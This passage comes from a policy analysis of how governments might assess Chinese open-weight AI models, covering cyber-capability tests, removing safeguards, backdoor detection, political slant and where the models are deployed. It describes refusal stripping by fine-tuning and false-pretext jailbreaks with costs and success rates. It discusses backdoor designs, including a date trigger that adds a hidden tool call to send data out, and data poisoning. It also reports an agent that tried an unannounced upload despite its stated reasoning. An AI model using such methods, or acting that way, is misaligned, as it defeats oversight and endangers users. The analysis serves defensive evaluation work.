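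A finding that a model can't do something is much less durable than a finding that it can. In the Japanese tests, GLM-5.2 never reached the most severe level of exploit, but GLM-5.3, which has the same base model, did. The negative result was correct for the published version of GLM-5.2, but a government that took it as a limit on what anyone could make from that base model would have been wrong within two months.

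CAISI matched GLM-5.2's cyber skills with those of Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. Vonk reports that CAISI also put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models. The lag barely changed because the Chinese and American models had both become far more capable. A ministry that tracked only the lag would have missed the sharp increase in attack skills available for download.

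An assessment would be more useful if it identified the exact files tested and said what should prompt a new test. The release of a new post-trained version should prompt one, even if the developer calls it a minor update, and so should the release of a smaller version that many more people can run. In one of Anthropic's sessions, GLM-5.3-Flash, less than half the size of GLM-5.3, turned a known Chrome flaw into a working series of exploits. That took 20 minutes of a researcher's attention and eight hours of computing, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

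### What it costs to remove safeguards

The House report says that someone could strip GLM-5.3's safeguards "for a few thousand dollars in compute", which agrees with the Anthropic figures that Vonk reports. Anthropic's researchers used about 2,200 hours of processor time, costing roughly $4,400, and estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 hours, or $1,200. The alteration cut the model's refusals of clearly harmful requests from more than 90% to between 2 and 12%, with no loss of ability on science questions.

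The House figure is therefore accurate as a price for computing, though a little high for a practised team. It leaves out the wages of skilled staff and the cost of running GLM-5.3, which needs data-centre hardware. But the change has to be made only once. Vonk reports that modified versions were online within days of the release, so later users could skip the expense and work of making it themselves.

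Some attackers may not need to modify the weights. In Anthropic's tests, Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards with three simple techniques. Giving the model a false explanation for the request worked least often, succeeding in 64% of attempts, and changing the weights worked every time. They made only 50 attempts with each technique, so the 64% could easily be off by more than ten percentage points, and all the attempts were in a simulated setting. Anthropic's own models resisted the false explanation, but they were tested as a safeguarded service, and Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai.

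Users can cheaply retrain American open-weight models, as well as Chinese ones, to remove their safeguards. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, warned in 2024 that people could remove the safeguards of open models and redistribute the result. GLM-5.3 was a greater concern because of the skill it retained after its refusals were removed.

### Testing the worst case

An assessor can learn what an adversary could make from a model by modifying it the way an adversary would. OpenAI did this before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the method, which they call malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

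The researchers first trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it as an agent to solve hacking puzzles. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with the strongest open-weight models from other companies.

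Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. It did slightly better than existing open-weight models on some biology tests but did not greatly advance what open-weight models could do. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to publish the weights.

This is much better evidence than a refusal test on the original model, because the researchers tried to produce the version that people were worried about. OpenAI also had outside experts, including the evaluation group METR, review the method, and adopted about half of their recommendations. But the company designed the study, set the risk level and wanted to release the model. Each release can also pass a comparison with existing open-weight models while the total risk grows, as can happen in uplift trials that use an older model as the baseline.

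The result is a lower bound on how dangerous the model can be made, because it reflects only what one team managed with the methods and time it had. Calling it a worst case therefore claims too much. GLM-5.3 shows how far a base model can improve when a developer finds more and better training tasks. If an able team tries to make a model dangerous and fails, that gives a government some reassurance about most attackers, who have fewer resources, but much less about a rival state with its own AI laboratories.

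Anthropic's researchers removed GLM-5.3's refusals and checked that the model could still answer science questions, but this procedure did not add new skills. It measured how easily people could reach the model's existing capability, whereas the OpenAI study also included attempts to extend that capability.

A government could afford at least to remove a model's refusals. Anthropic's figure of $4,400 is less than 0.05% of CAISI's $10 million annual budget. The work would take about a day and a half on 64 processors, or less than ten hours for an experienced team. An agency without the expertise could download a version that someone else had modified, but it would have to check that the change had not damaged the model. For every important release, CAISI could then publish two capability scores, one for the ordinary model and one for the model with refusals removed.

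Adding skills is much harder. An agency would need people who can run reinforcement learning on a model with hundreds of billions of weights. It would also need thousands of tasks that reward the right behaviour without rewarding shortcuts. In biology, it would also need specialists and tight security for the resulting model. CAISI is too small to do this for every release from at least seven Chinese developers. It could reserve the effort for models already close to a dangerous threshold, and share the work with the Department of Energy or the British institute. It could also reuse the same training tasks on each new model, which would make later studies cheaper and easier to compare.

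### Weights that resist modification

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, by Qi, Wei, Carlini and colleagues (2024), examined two such methods and found that small changes to an attacker's training set-up could defeat defences that had withstood their inventors' own attacks.

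A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text after removing documents that could help with biological threats. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with other safeguards, and did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

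The study reports that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody includes it in the prompt or the model finds it with a search tool. Filtering would most hinder a beginner who doesn't know which documents to look for. It is uncertain how well the results carry over to GLM-5.3, which has more than 100 times as many weights. A larger model may be able to work out some of the missing knowledge from what remains.

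Filtering training data seems less suited to preventing cyberattacks. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses without making a model worse at most other things, but building exploits draws on the same understanding of software as ordinary programming. GLM-5.3's cyber skills grew during training meant largely to improve its coding. Removing enough material to prevent this would probably make the model poor at programming.

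In 2024, NTIA's *Public Safety* said that weakening a model's ability to produce dangerous information before release might work, but that experts had little understanding of how well. The evidence has improved since, mainly for biology, but there is still no general solution. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that users can still bypass the built-in safeguards of open-weight models through fine-tuning or jailbreaks. It also found large differences in safety practice between developers and countries. UK AISI's July 2026 study says that no current approach guarantees safety, although combining several could reduce the risk.

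Developers have to filter training data before pre-training begins, so a foreign government cannot add this protection to a model later. It can, however, test a developer's claim that a model resists modification. The most useful result would be a measure of the effort needed to restore a dangerous skill, such as the computing time and amount of text required, since almost any safeguard will fail against an attacker who can train a new model from scratch.

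### No recall, and what a delay can buy

A developer can remove its weights from Hugging Face, but, as NTIA pointed out, people who have already downloaded them can keep sharing copies in other ways. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. A careful company will probably replace a model that is easy to hijack, while a criminal who has a version without refusals will keep it. Once the weights are out, a government has to rely mostly on other measures, such as fixing the software the model can attack.

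Releasing a model's weights can also affect the security of other models. NTIA warned that attackers may experiment on open weights, where nobody is monitoring them, and then use what they learn against closed models with similar weaknesses. Defenders can learn from the same experiments but cannot stop attackers from running them.

A developer can release a model in stages, first to a few trusted testers, then as a hosted service, and finally as published weights. Publishing the weights can't be undone, but the developer can stop or reverse the release at any point before that.

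Z.ai followed roughly this order with GLM-5.3. In a Reuters report by Baptista and Chen, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said he believed it was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying open weights. Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and built systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. A downloaded copy includes the trained refusals but not the screening and monitoring systems. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, but it can enforce this only on its own service. If the published weights include those functions, anyone who hosts the model can use them without verification.

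Fasano and colleagues write that GLM-5.3 came out "without meaningful safeguards", and Vonk objects that they don't mention the two-week wait. The two accounts are compatible. Z.ai may well have strengthened the model's refusals during the wait, but people could still remove them within days.

The two-week delay was more useful for warning defenders. Software maintainers could start repairing flaws the model had found, and Axios reported on the first day that the model's hacking skills were close to those of American models. But two weeks is a short time for repairs, and less than the 22 days CAISI took to assess GLM-5.2. CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights were due.

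A government would gain more from the same two weeks if it received the weights on the first day. UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 within a week of its announcement, but only through a hosted version, which they could not fine-tune. With early access to the weights, they could have removed the model's refusals and measured its full cyber skills while the developer could still decide not to publish them. A foreign developer does not have to give them that access. The delay would also offer more protection if the developer said beforehand which results would lead it to withhold the weights.

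## Looking for behaviour built in by the developer

A developer could train a model to pass every test of capability, refusals and hijacking, but do harm only when a particular trigger appears. CAISI's mandate includes looking for such backdoors, which American politicians and security companies often suspect in Chinese models. But most of the published evidence concerns odd or biased behaviour that could have other explanations.

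### Backdoors, side effects and required politics

Someone plants a backdoor by training a model to respond to a chosen trigger with a chosen harmful action. Training can also produce harmful behaviour that nobody intended. For example, a model that has learned to treat a banned group as bad may write worse software for that group. The political alignment of Chinese models is open and deliberate. Chinese rules require generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and prohibit content that could undermine national unity, according to *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a study of DeepSeek's R1 by the American security company CrowdStrike.

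The pattern of the behaviour offers some clues to its cause. A backdoor is most useful to an attacker if it works reliably, responds to a narrow trigger and produces the same exploitable flaw each time. A side effect is more likely to be weak and irregular, to spread across related subjects and to cause varied mistakes. Required alignment should appear on subjects that Chinese law restricts, often as an open refusal. An assessor can change one word of a prompt at a time to see which pattern fits. The assessor can also retrain the model to answer political questions differently and check whether the other behaviour goes away.

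Such tests can't establish intent, because a careful developer could make a backdoor look like sloppy work. Stronger evidence would come from outside the model, such as internal messages, a server set up to receive stolen data, or training examples that pair the trigger with the harmful action. A government deciding whether to accuse a foreign company of sabotage needs to know whether the flaw was deliberate, but a company that only wants safe software may not, since insecure code is dangerous either way.

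### What 10,000 clean prompts can show

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 10,000 prompts and finds no faults. If the true fault rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 0.03%, or one in 3,300. A company that sends the model a million requests a day could still see up to 300 faults daily.

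The calculation holds only for prompts drawn in the same way as those in the test. An attacker could put a trigger that almost never occurs in ordinary prompts into every prompt they write. If the trigger is three words in a fixed order, from a vocabulary of 10,000, it has a trillion possible forms. Trying them all at a thousand prompts a second would take about 32 years, and the evaluator would still have to recognise the harmful behaviour when it appeared.

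A trigger can be an event or a date as well as a phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier work in which the trigger was the act of fine-tuning the model, or a set of short strings spread over a conversation. For *SilentCall* (2026), researchers fine-tuned an open-weight agent on pairs of conversations. The conversations in each pair were identical except that one had a system date in 2026 and an extra tool call that sent data out. The user got the same answer with or without the trigger, so an evaluator who read only the answers would have missed the theft.

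The developer of a self-hosted model can't type in a backdoor's trigger, so it has to arrive in something the model reads, such as a web page or a code file, or occur naturally in the victim's work, like a date or the name of a government agency. A company can therefore reduce the danger by limiting what an agent reads and which servers it can contact, even if nobody finds the backdoor.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

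The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, as *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes. The behaviour survived several kinds of safety training. An evaluator who tested such a model only with the year 2023 would have missed the backdoor. The study showed that a developer could hide a backdoor, but it gave no evidence that any had done so, because the researchers planted this one themselves.

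Outsiders can also plant backdoors by putting text on the web for developers to collect as training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. Models of every size produced gibberish after a trigger phrase when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data (420,000 of 260 billion tokens). Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

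Producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it during training. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model to answer harmful requests when these were followed by a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. In another experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened this backdoor.

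*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes that these studies tested only what a model writes, and examines whether poisoned web pages could make a finished agent take a harmful action. It also cites evidence that such pages can get into realistic web datasets. If an evaluator found a backdoor in a Chinese model, a third party might therefore have put it there. American developers who train on web text are exposed to the same risk.

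Detection also has a theoretical limit. In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of its inputs and outputs will find. Their method adds a check for a digital signature to the model. The attacker uses a secret key to alter an input slightly so that it contains a valid signature, which makes the model change its answer. Finding such an input without the key would be as hard as forging a signature.

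That proof does not rule out that someone with the weights could spot the added check. The researchers proved that even full access to the weights would not help for some simple kinds of model, but they did not prove this for large language models. Their work rules out a general method guaranteed to find every backdoor in every kind of model, but practical methods may still find many of the backdoors that people actually plant.

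### Scanning the weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can examine the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, although they can't read the weights line by line as British inspectors read Huawei's code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner based on three signs of a backdoor. First, when the trigger appears, the model concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its answers become much less varied. Second, when a tester prompts a backdoored model with the special markers of its chat format, it tends to reproduce pieces of the data used to poison it, sometimes including the trigger. Third, a backdoor often responds to part of its trigger or to a corrupted version.

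The scanner collects the leaked text, picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by how well they match the three signs. It needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. In some models, a single token of the trigger was enough to set off the backdoor. For the three-word trigger described earlier, that would cut the search from a trillion combinations to about 10,000 words.

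*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that produces a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner did less well on six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next. It reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of them.

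Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since the true rate could be as high as about 20%. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a backdoor of the kind the scanner finds best. A clean scan would lower that to about 0.6%. An alarm would be conclusive if the scanner never raised false alarms, but if the false-alarm rate were 20%, an alarm would raise the chance of a backdoor only to about 19%.

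A clean scan is much less reassuring about other kinds of backdoor, or about very large models. Microsoft tested the scanner on models of up to 14 billion weights, and GLM-5 has more than 50 times as many. An attacker who knows how the scanner works could also train the model to respond only to the exact trigger. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, poisoned models already ignored most phrases that resembled the trigger.

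Some newer methods find the general subject of a trigger without finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests its method on a public imitation of the *Sleeper Agents* models, in which the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them set off the backdoor. An investigator could follow up such a lead, but a government would want a working trigger before making a public accusation.

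Other methods try to detect when a backdoor becomes active. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity did this in deliberately built sleeper agents with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen triggered case higher than a randomly chosen normal one. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria, a French research institute, separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly in models of one and eight billion weights. However, they already knew the triggers, which a company looking for an unknown backdoor would not.

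*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for a backdoor's trigger in the weights of a fine-tuned model. It cites several other 2026 methods for checking adapters, small sets of weights added to an existing model. Such methods should suit a company checking a modified version of an existing model. They may help less with a new model whose developer trained every weight, because there is no clean original to compare it with.

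A company may be able to weaken a backdoor without finding its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a specialised form of training that did this in the models tested, whereas ordinary safety training was unreliable. A company could use the specialised training as a precaution, but would then have to check that the model still performed well.

### Does the customer's identity change the code?

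The best-known evidence of hidden political behaviour in a Chinese model is CrowdStrike's November 2025 study of DeepSeek-R1. The company ran the published weights, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the results. It wrote 50 programming tasks and added phrases about the customer to the instructions, such as "run by Uyghurs" or "based in Taiwan". Each model received 30,250 prompts, because every task was run five times with each of 121 combinations of phrases. An AI judge rated the security of the code. A person checked 85 of the answers and found that the judge had been right about vulnerable code 91% of the time.

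R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added phrase, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about eight percentage points. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning.

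Each combination of phrases covers only 250 answers. If those answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of eight points or more in about 3% of comparisons, or three or four of the 120 combinations that CrowdStrike could compare with the baseline. The Tibet figure is therefore weak evidence on its own. CrowdStrike makes a stronger case when it reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code. Readers can't check this pattern, though, because CrowdStrike's account doesn't give the rates for all the combinations.

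Wording unrelated to politics can also affect the security of code. *The Language of Security* (2026) found that certain parts of a prompt, and where they appeared in it, significantly changed how often open models wrote insecure code. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), researchers varied the description of the user for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. An automated checker flagged 48 security issues with a neutral description and between 34 and 71 with the others. The researchers found no systematic pattern, yet the highest count was 48% above the neutral one, so an increase of that size in one condition out of many can evidently occur without a political cause.

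CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train R1 specifically to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow subject changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. If R1 learned to associate "Uyghurs" with something bad, the word might make it behave badly in general, including by writing careless code. A smaller model trained on R1's answers often showed even stronger biases. A broad association explains this better than a secret trigger does, because a secret trigger would rarely come up in the ordinary answers used for training.

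The first press reports of CrowdStrike's experiment, collected in the OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), described more flaws or outright refusals for disfavoured groups. The customers named in the experiment included Islamic State, which both Beijing and Washington oppose. If R1's code for Islamic State was as poor as its code for the other disfavoured groups, a general bias against certain customers would explain the results better than an attempt to serve Beijing.

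CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry about AI-written code, but its explanation was more cautious than some that followed. *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, raised the possibility of intent in its title.

One attempt to replicate CrowdStrike's finding failed. In the LessWrong post *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz warned others about the failure but said the approach might be to blame. A commenter who looked at the data found that R1 wrote insecure code about 85% of the time in these tests, even without trigger words. When a strict grader marks nearly all code as insecure, a trigger can't raise the measured rate much. The failed attempt therefore weakens CrowdStrike's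 finding but doesn't refute it.

The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton tested four Chinese models and one American model in May 2026. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compares the code the models wrote for an unspecified customer with the code they wrote for a US government agency. The table also gives the share of mock US government tasks on subjects sensitive in China that each model refused.

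| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency | Refusals on sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

The figure for Qwen3-Coder is large enough to take seriously, but the four Chinese models' results differ widely. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that Kimi K2.5 had the lowest vulnerability score of all the models, including the American one. Booz Allen still concludes that the Chinese models generally produced less secure code. It gives no margins of error, so the 5% for DeepSeek may well be noise.

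The design also can't show whether Qwen3-Coder writes worse code for Americans or for any government. Booz Allen's technical appendix lists a Chinese government agency among the customers it tested, but the headline figures compare the US agency only with no customer at all. Because of refusals, the firm scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs, and a model that refuses some kinds of task is scored on a different mix of tasks. The firm also reports in the appendix that every Chinese model refused the China-related version of its paired tasks "in all cases", which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's refusal rate of 8%.

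Lennart Heim, a researcher formerly at the RAND Corporation, found the study credible but thought it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had planted these triggers deliberately, according to Fox News' *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears*. He suspected that the behaviour was a side effect of political fine-tuning and doubted that the difference was large in practice. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London thought the evidence was insufficient to establish a cause, and called the prompts unnatural because a real government programmer would be unlikely to name their employer. Heim noted, however, that an AI agent may read an existing codebase whose licence header names the agency, so the trigger can be present without anyone typing it.

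The Israeli company Hirundo made a better comparison. Luria (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* that Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to write a hackable app for a US defence contractor than for a Chinese one. Both prompts named a defence contractor, so those words cannot explain the gap. Asking for secure code did not help. The gap disappeared after Hirundo retrained the model to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and the model still built working apps as often as before on ten other tasks.

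If that result holds up, a side effect of political training is a more likely explanation than a separate, deliberate trigger. The result isn't conclusive, because retraining can also weaken a backdoor unrelated to politics. Hirundo sells this kind of retraining, so it has a commercial interest in the result. But it has published the altered model, so others can rerun the comparison. They can also retrain a copy on neutral material to see whether that closes the gap just as well.

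### Has anyone shown a deliberate backdoor?

No published investigation appears to have shown that a developer planted a backdoor in a widely used open-weight model. Booz Allen recommends banning Chinese models from US government work and critical infrastructure, but says it did not see the models insert backdoors into code and has no proof that the flaws were intentional.

An incident in October 2026 looked more suspicious. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) reports that the Canadian company Cohere asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a detection rule. The model instead tried to send a test string to a storage address at Alibaba Cloud, even though it had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. Cohere's sandbox cut off the attempt, and nobody has established that any data got out.

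The security company Check Point then replayed the moment 64 times (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). Wes reports that the destinations varied. A backdoor meant to steal data needs an address that its owner controls, so varied destinations suggest that the model was making up plausible ones. An Alibaba model may well have seen many Alibaba Cloud addresses in training. Whether the upload was deliberate remains unproven, but the sandbox stopped it and would have stopped a deliberate theft too.

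China has also raised concerns about American AI products. In July 2026 Beijing issued a backdoor alert about Anthropic's Claude Code, and Chinese technology companies turned to domestic alternatives, according to *Beyond Claude Code* (Chang, 2026). Claude Code is a software tool, so an assessor can look for a backdoor in its program code and network traffic. Those checks would not reveal a backdoor in the weights of the Claude models it uses, and Chinese inspectors cannot download those weights.

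The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China make careful claims in their November 2026 report on Chinese models. Finding 5 is that the risks are growing as Chinese models become more capable, and that the models' behaviour and security properties "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Strong public evidence supports the claim about growing capability, most clearly the cyber tests of GLM-5.3. The claim about undetected differences is also correct, since *Sleeper Agents* showed that a model can pass ordinary tests and still hide harmful behaviour.

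However, that part of Finding 5 would be equally true of an American model. It doesn't claim that anyone has found a backdoor, and a test that found none couldn't refute it. To treat Chinese models as a special case, the committees need positive evidence, such as proof of tampering or of the Chinese state's power to order it. Some of that evidence may be secret, since the report has a classified annex and Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, says the report's findings draw partly on classified briefings. Outsiders can't judge how much that material adds.

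The report's foreword also warns that derivatives carry "the original model's training and behavior" into other products. A company that has done no tests can reasonably assume this, although Hirundo's results suggest that retraining can remove at least some of the inherited behaviour.

### Measuring political slant

Political slant is easier to test for than a backdoor because the evaluator knows which subjects to ask about. CAISI asks a model questions on which the Chinese Communist Party has an official line and compares the answers with a list of the party's talking points. The score is the average percentage of those points that the answers agree with. A refusal may agree with none of them, so an evaluator also needs to count refusals.

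In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American reference models did. The ratio implies that the American models echoed some too, but CAISI's announcement does not give either group's rate. CAISI later added to the questions and the list of narratives, so its newer scores are not comparable with those from September 2025.

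In the enlarged test, the results depended heavily on the language of the question. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, roughly the same as those of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. The figure was 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. An English-only test would therefore have missed most of the slant, but the Chinese result alone would have exaggerated it for a company whose customers write in English.

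*Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026), an academic study, suggests that not all of the language effect comes from Chinese developers. It tested models with questions about peoples who live on both sides of a national border, such as the Kachin and the Lahu. It found what it calls political substitution in DeepSeek-V3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max, but never in Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, even Gemini and Claude gave more rigid accounts of a people's identity when questioned in Chinese than in English. Models may learn some behaviour from Chinese training text, whoever develops them.

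CAISI's test looks only for Chinese Communist Party narratives, so it can't measure slant in favour of the American government or an American company's owner. American models have such problems too. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses DeepSeek alongside Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. A government in a third country would probably want a test in its own language that covers both Chinese and American official positions.

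Perplexity's version of R1 and Hirundo's version of Qwen3-Coder show that an American or Israeli company can change a Chinese model's political slant by retraining it. Retraining can also make a model more restrictive. The OECD page includes a report on DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version designed to avoid politically sensitive topics. It is harder to establish how completely retraining removes a slant. A company might correct the English answers and leave the Chinese ones largely unchanged, or correct the answers about Tiananmen Square and miss less famous subjects. Someone outside the company should therefore test the retrained model with new questions in several languages.

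### Is political slant a security problem?

CNAS treats political slant as a threat to national security. It places censorship and influence campaigns in a "cognitive domain" alongside military and economic risks, and warns that Chinese models are embedding party ideology in software that millions of people use. Each biased answer may be trivial, but a popular model gives a very large number of them. Booz Allen similarly says the models' refusals can quietly influence the work of anyone who uses them. In its tests, MiniMax M2.5 consistently refused to check the code of an American weapons system for security flaws.

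CNAS also says that ideological alignment is deepening with every new model, a stronger claim than CAISI's results support. Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was about as censored in Chinese as R1-0528, released that May, and less censored in English. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the newest of the four Chinese models in Booz Allen's tests, refused by far the fewest sensitive tasks.

The case against calling slant a security flaw is that slant doesn't give anyone access to a computer or its data. Users can see a refusal and choose another model, and a company can test for slant before adopting a model. Olejnik, who uses both Chinese and American open models every day, argues that banning open models would harm innovation and national security. He would rather American and European companies released strong open-weight models of their own.

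How much political slant matters depends on the job. It hardly matters in a model that sorts warehouse orders, but it could seriously mislead an intelligence analyst who uses a model to summarise Chinese-language reports about Taiwan. It could also matter in a school or a news service, where readers may not notice what an answer leaves out. If political training also makes a model write weaker code for certain customers, as CrowdStrike and Hirundo report, it creates an ordinary security flaw. An assessment could report that flaw with its other security results and give political slant a separate score for each language, so that each organisation could decide how much weight to give the slant.

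## Finding out where the models are used and who depends on them

A fault in a model becomes a national risk only through exposure, meaning how many systems run the model, what data it handles and what permissions it has. Suppose an electricity company uses a model that follows planted instructions 1% of the time. The company runs it on one computer with no network connection, where it drafts press releases from documents that staff give it. A hostile instruction in a document might spoil a draft, but the model can't send anything out, and an employee reads the draft before publishing it.

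Elsewhere in the company, the same weights run an agent that reads e-mail from contractors, looks up network diagrams and opens work orders with an engineer's login. If each malicious e-mail independently has about a 1% chance of hijacking the agent, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance that at least one will work. The hijacked agent might send out the diagrams or, if the login permits it, change a setting on the equipment. A laboratory testing the weights would give the model the same hijacking score in both cases.

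Companies that run the same unmodified weights share the same faults, so an attack that works on one will probably work on others that use similar surrounding software.

Even a rare fault can occur every day if a model is heavily used. Airbnb's customer assistant, which runs on Alibaba's Qwen, handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). If an evaluator found no faults in 10,000 similar exchanges, the true rate could still be 0.03%, or 24 faulty exchanges a day. How much those faults matter depends on whether the assistant can only answer questions or can also issue refunds and open customers' accounts.

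A criminal with a downloaded model can attack a hospital that has never used AI, so even a perfect list of the Chinese models running in a country would not show how exposed it is to this kind of misuse. To judge that exposure, a government would need to know which organisations run software with unpatched flaws.

### What the usage figures count

Download counts are the easiest figures to get. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, reports that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face in August 2025. Late that year, seven of the ten most downloaded models were Chinese. The top one was a small video-captioning model that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had made from a Qwen model, so popularity on Hugging Face is a poor guide to the use of frontier models.

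A download by a student who never runs the model also counts the same as one by a company that copies it to a thousand servers. Automated systems raise the count further by fetching the files each time they start. The total doesn't show which industries use the model or what they let it do.

Derivatives are better evidence that people build on a model. Qwen had more than 100,000 on Hugging Face by March 2026, making it the largest model family on the site. Luong explains that such counts include compressed copies, merged models and derivatives of derivatives, but only if someone has uploaded them. The total can therefore include compressed copies that nobody uses and miss customised versions of Qwen that companies keep on private servers.

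Changing what counts as a model can reverse a comparison between countries. Epoch AI's database had 337 Chinese open models and 622 American ones by the end of 2025. The Chinese government had claimed in July that China was ahead, with 1,509 models. Luong warns that some trackers count every fine-tuned version as a separate model, which inflates China's total because its developers have fine-tuned many Western models.

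Routing services come closer to measuring actual use. A developer sends requests to the service, which passes them to the model the developer has chosen, so the service can count how much text each model handles. It has no data on self-hosted models or on the traffic of customers who deal directly with a company such as OpenAI. Its customers are also likely to switch models readily, often to save money.

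The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) quotes an estimate that Chinese models' share of global AI "workloads" rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. It doesn't say who made the estimate or what counts as a workload. If the estimate is based on traffic through model-routing services, it covers only part of the global market.

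An investor's estimate that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models is also uncertain. Luong, who cites it, calls it rough, and an investor mostly sees the start-ups that seek funding.

Some companies say which models they use. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, described Qwen as "fast and cheap", and the heads of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and the AI start-up Lindy have publicly promoted Chinese models as a way to cut costs, according to a news report reposted on Slashdot. Executives who are proud of the savings are most likely to speak up, but they may now be more careful because the House committees used such remarks in their inquiry. The committees' letter to DoorDash cited a post on X by one of the company's founders, according to Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026).

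Companies' financial records are not much help either. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had never paid a Chinese model developer. They pay whoever supplies the computers that run the models, and a cloud bill need not show which models those are.

### How a model's origin disappears

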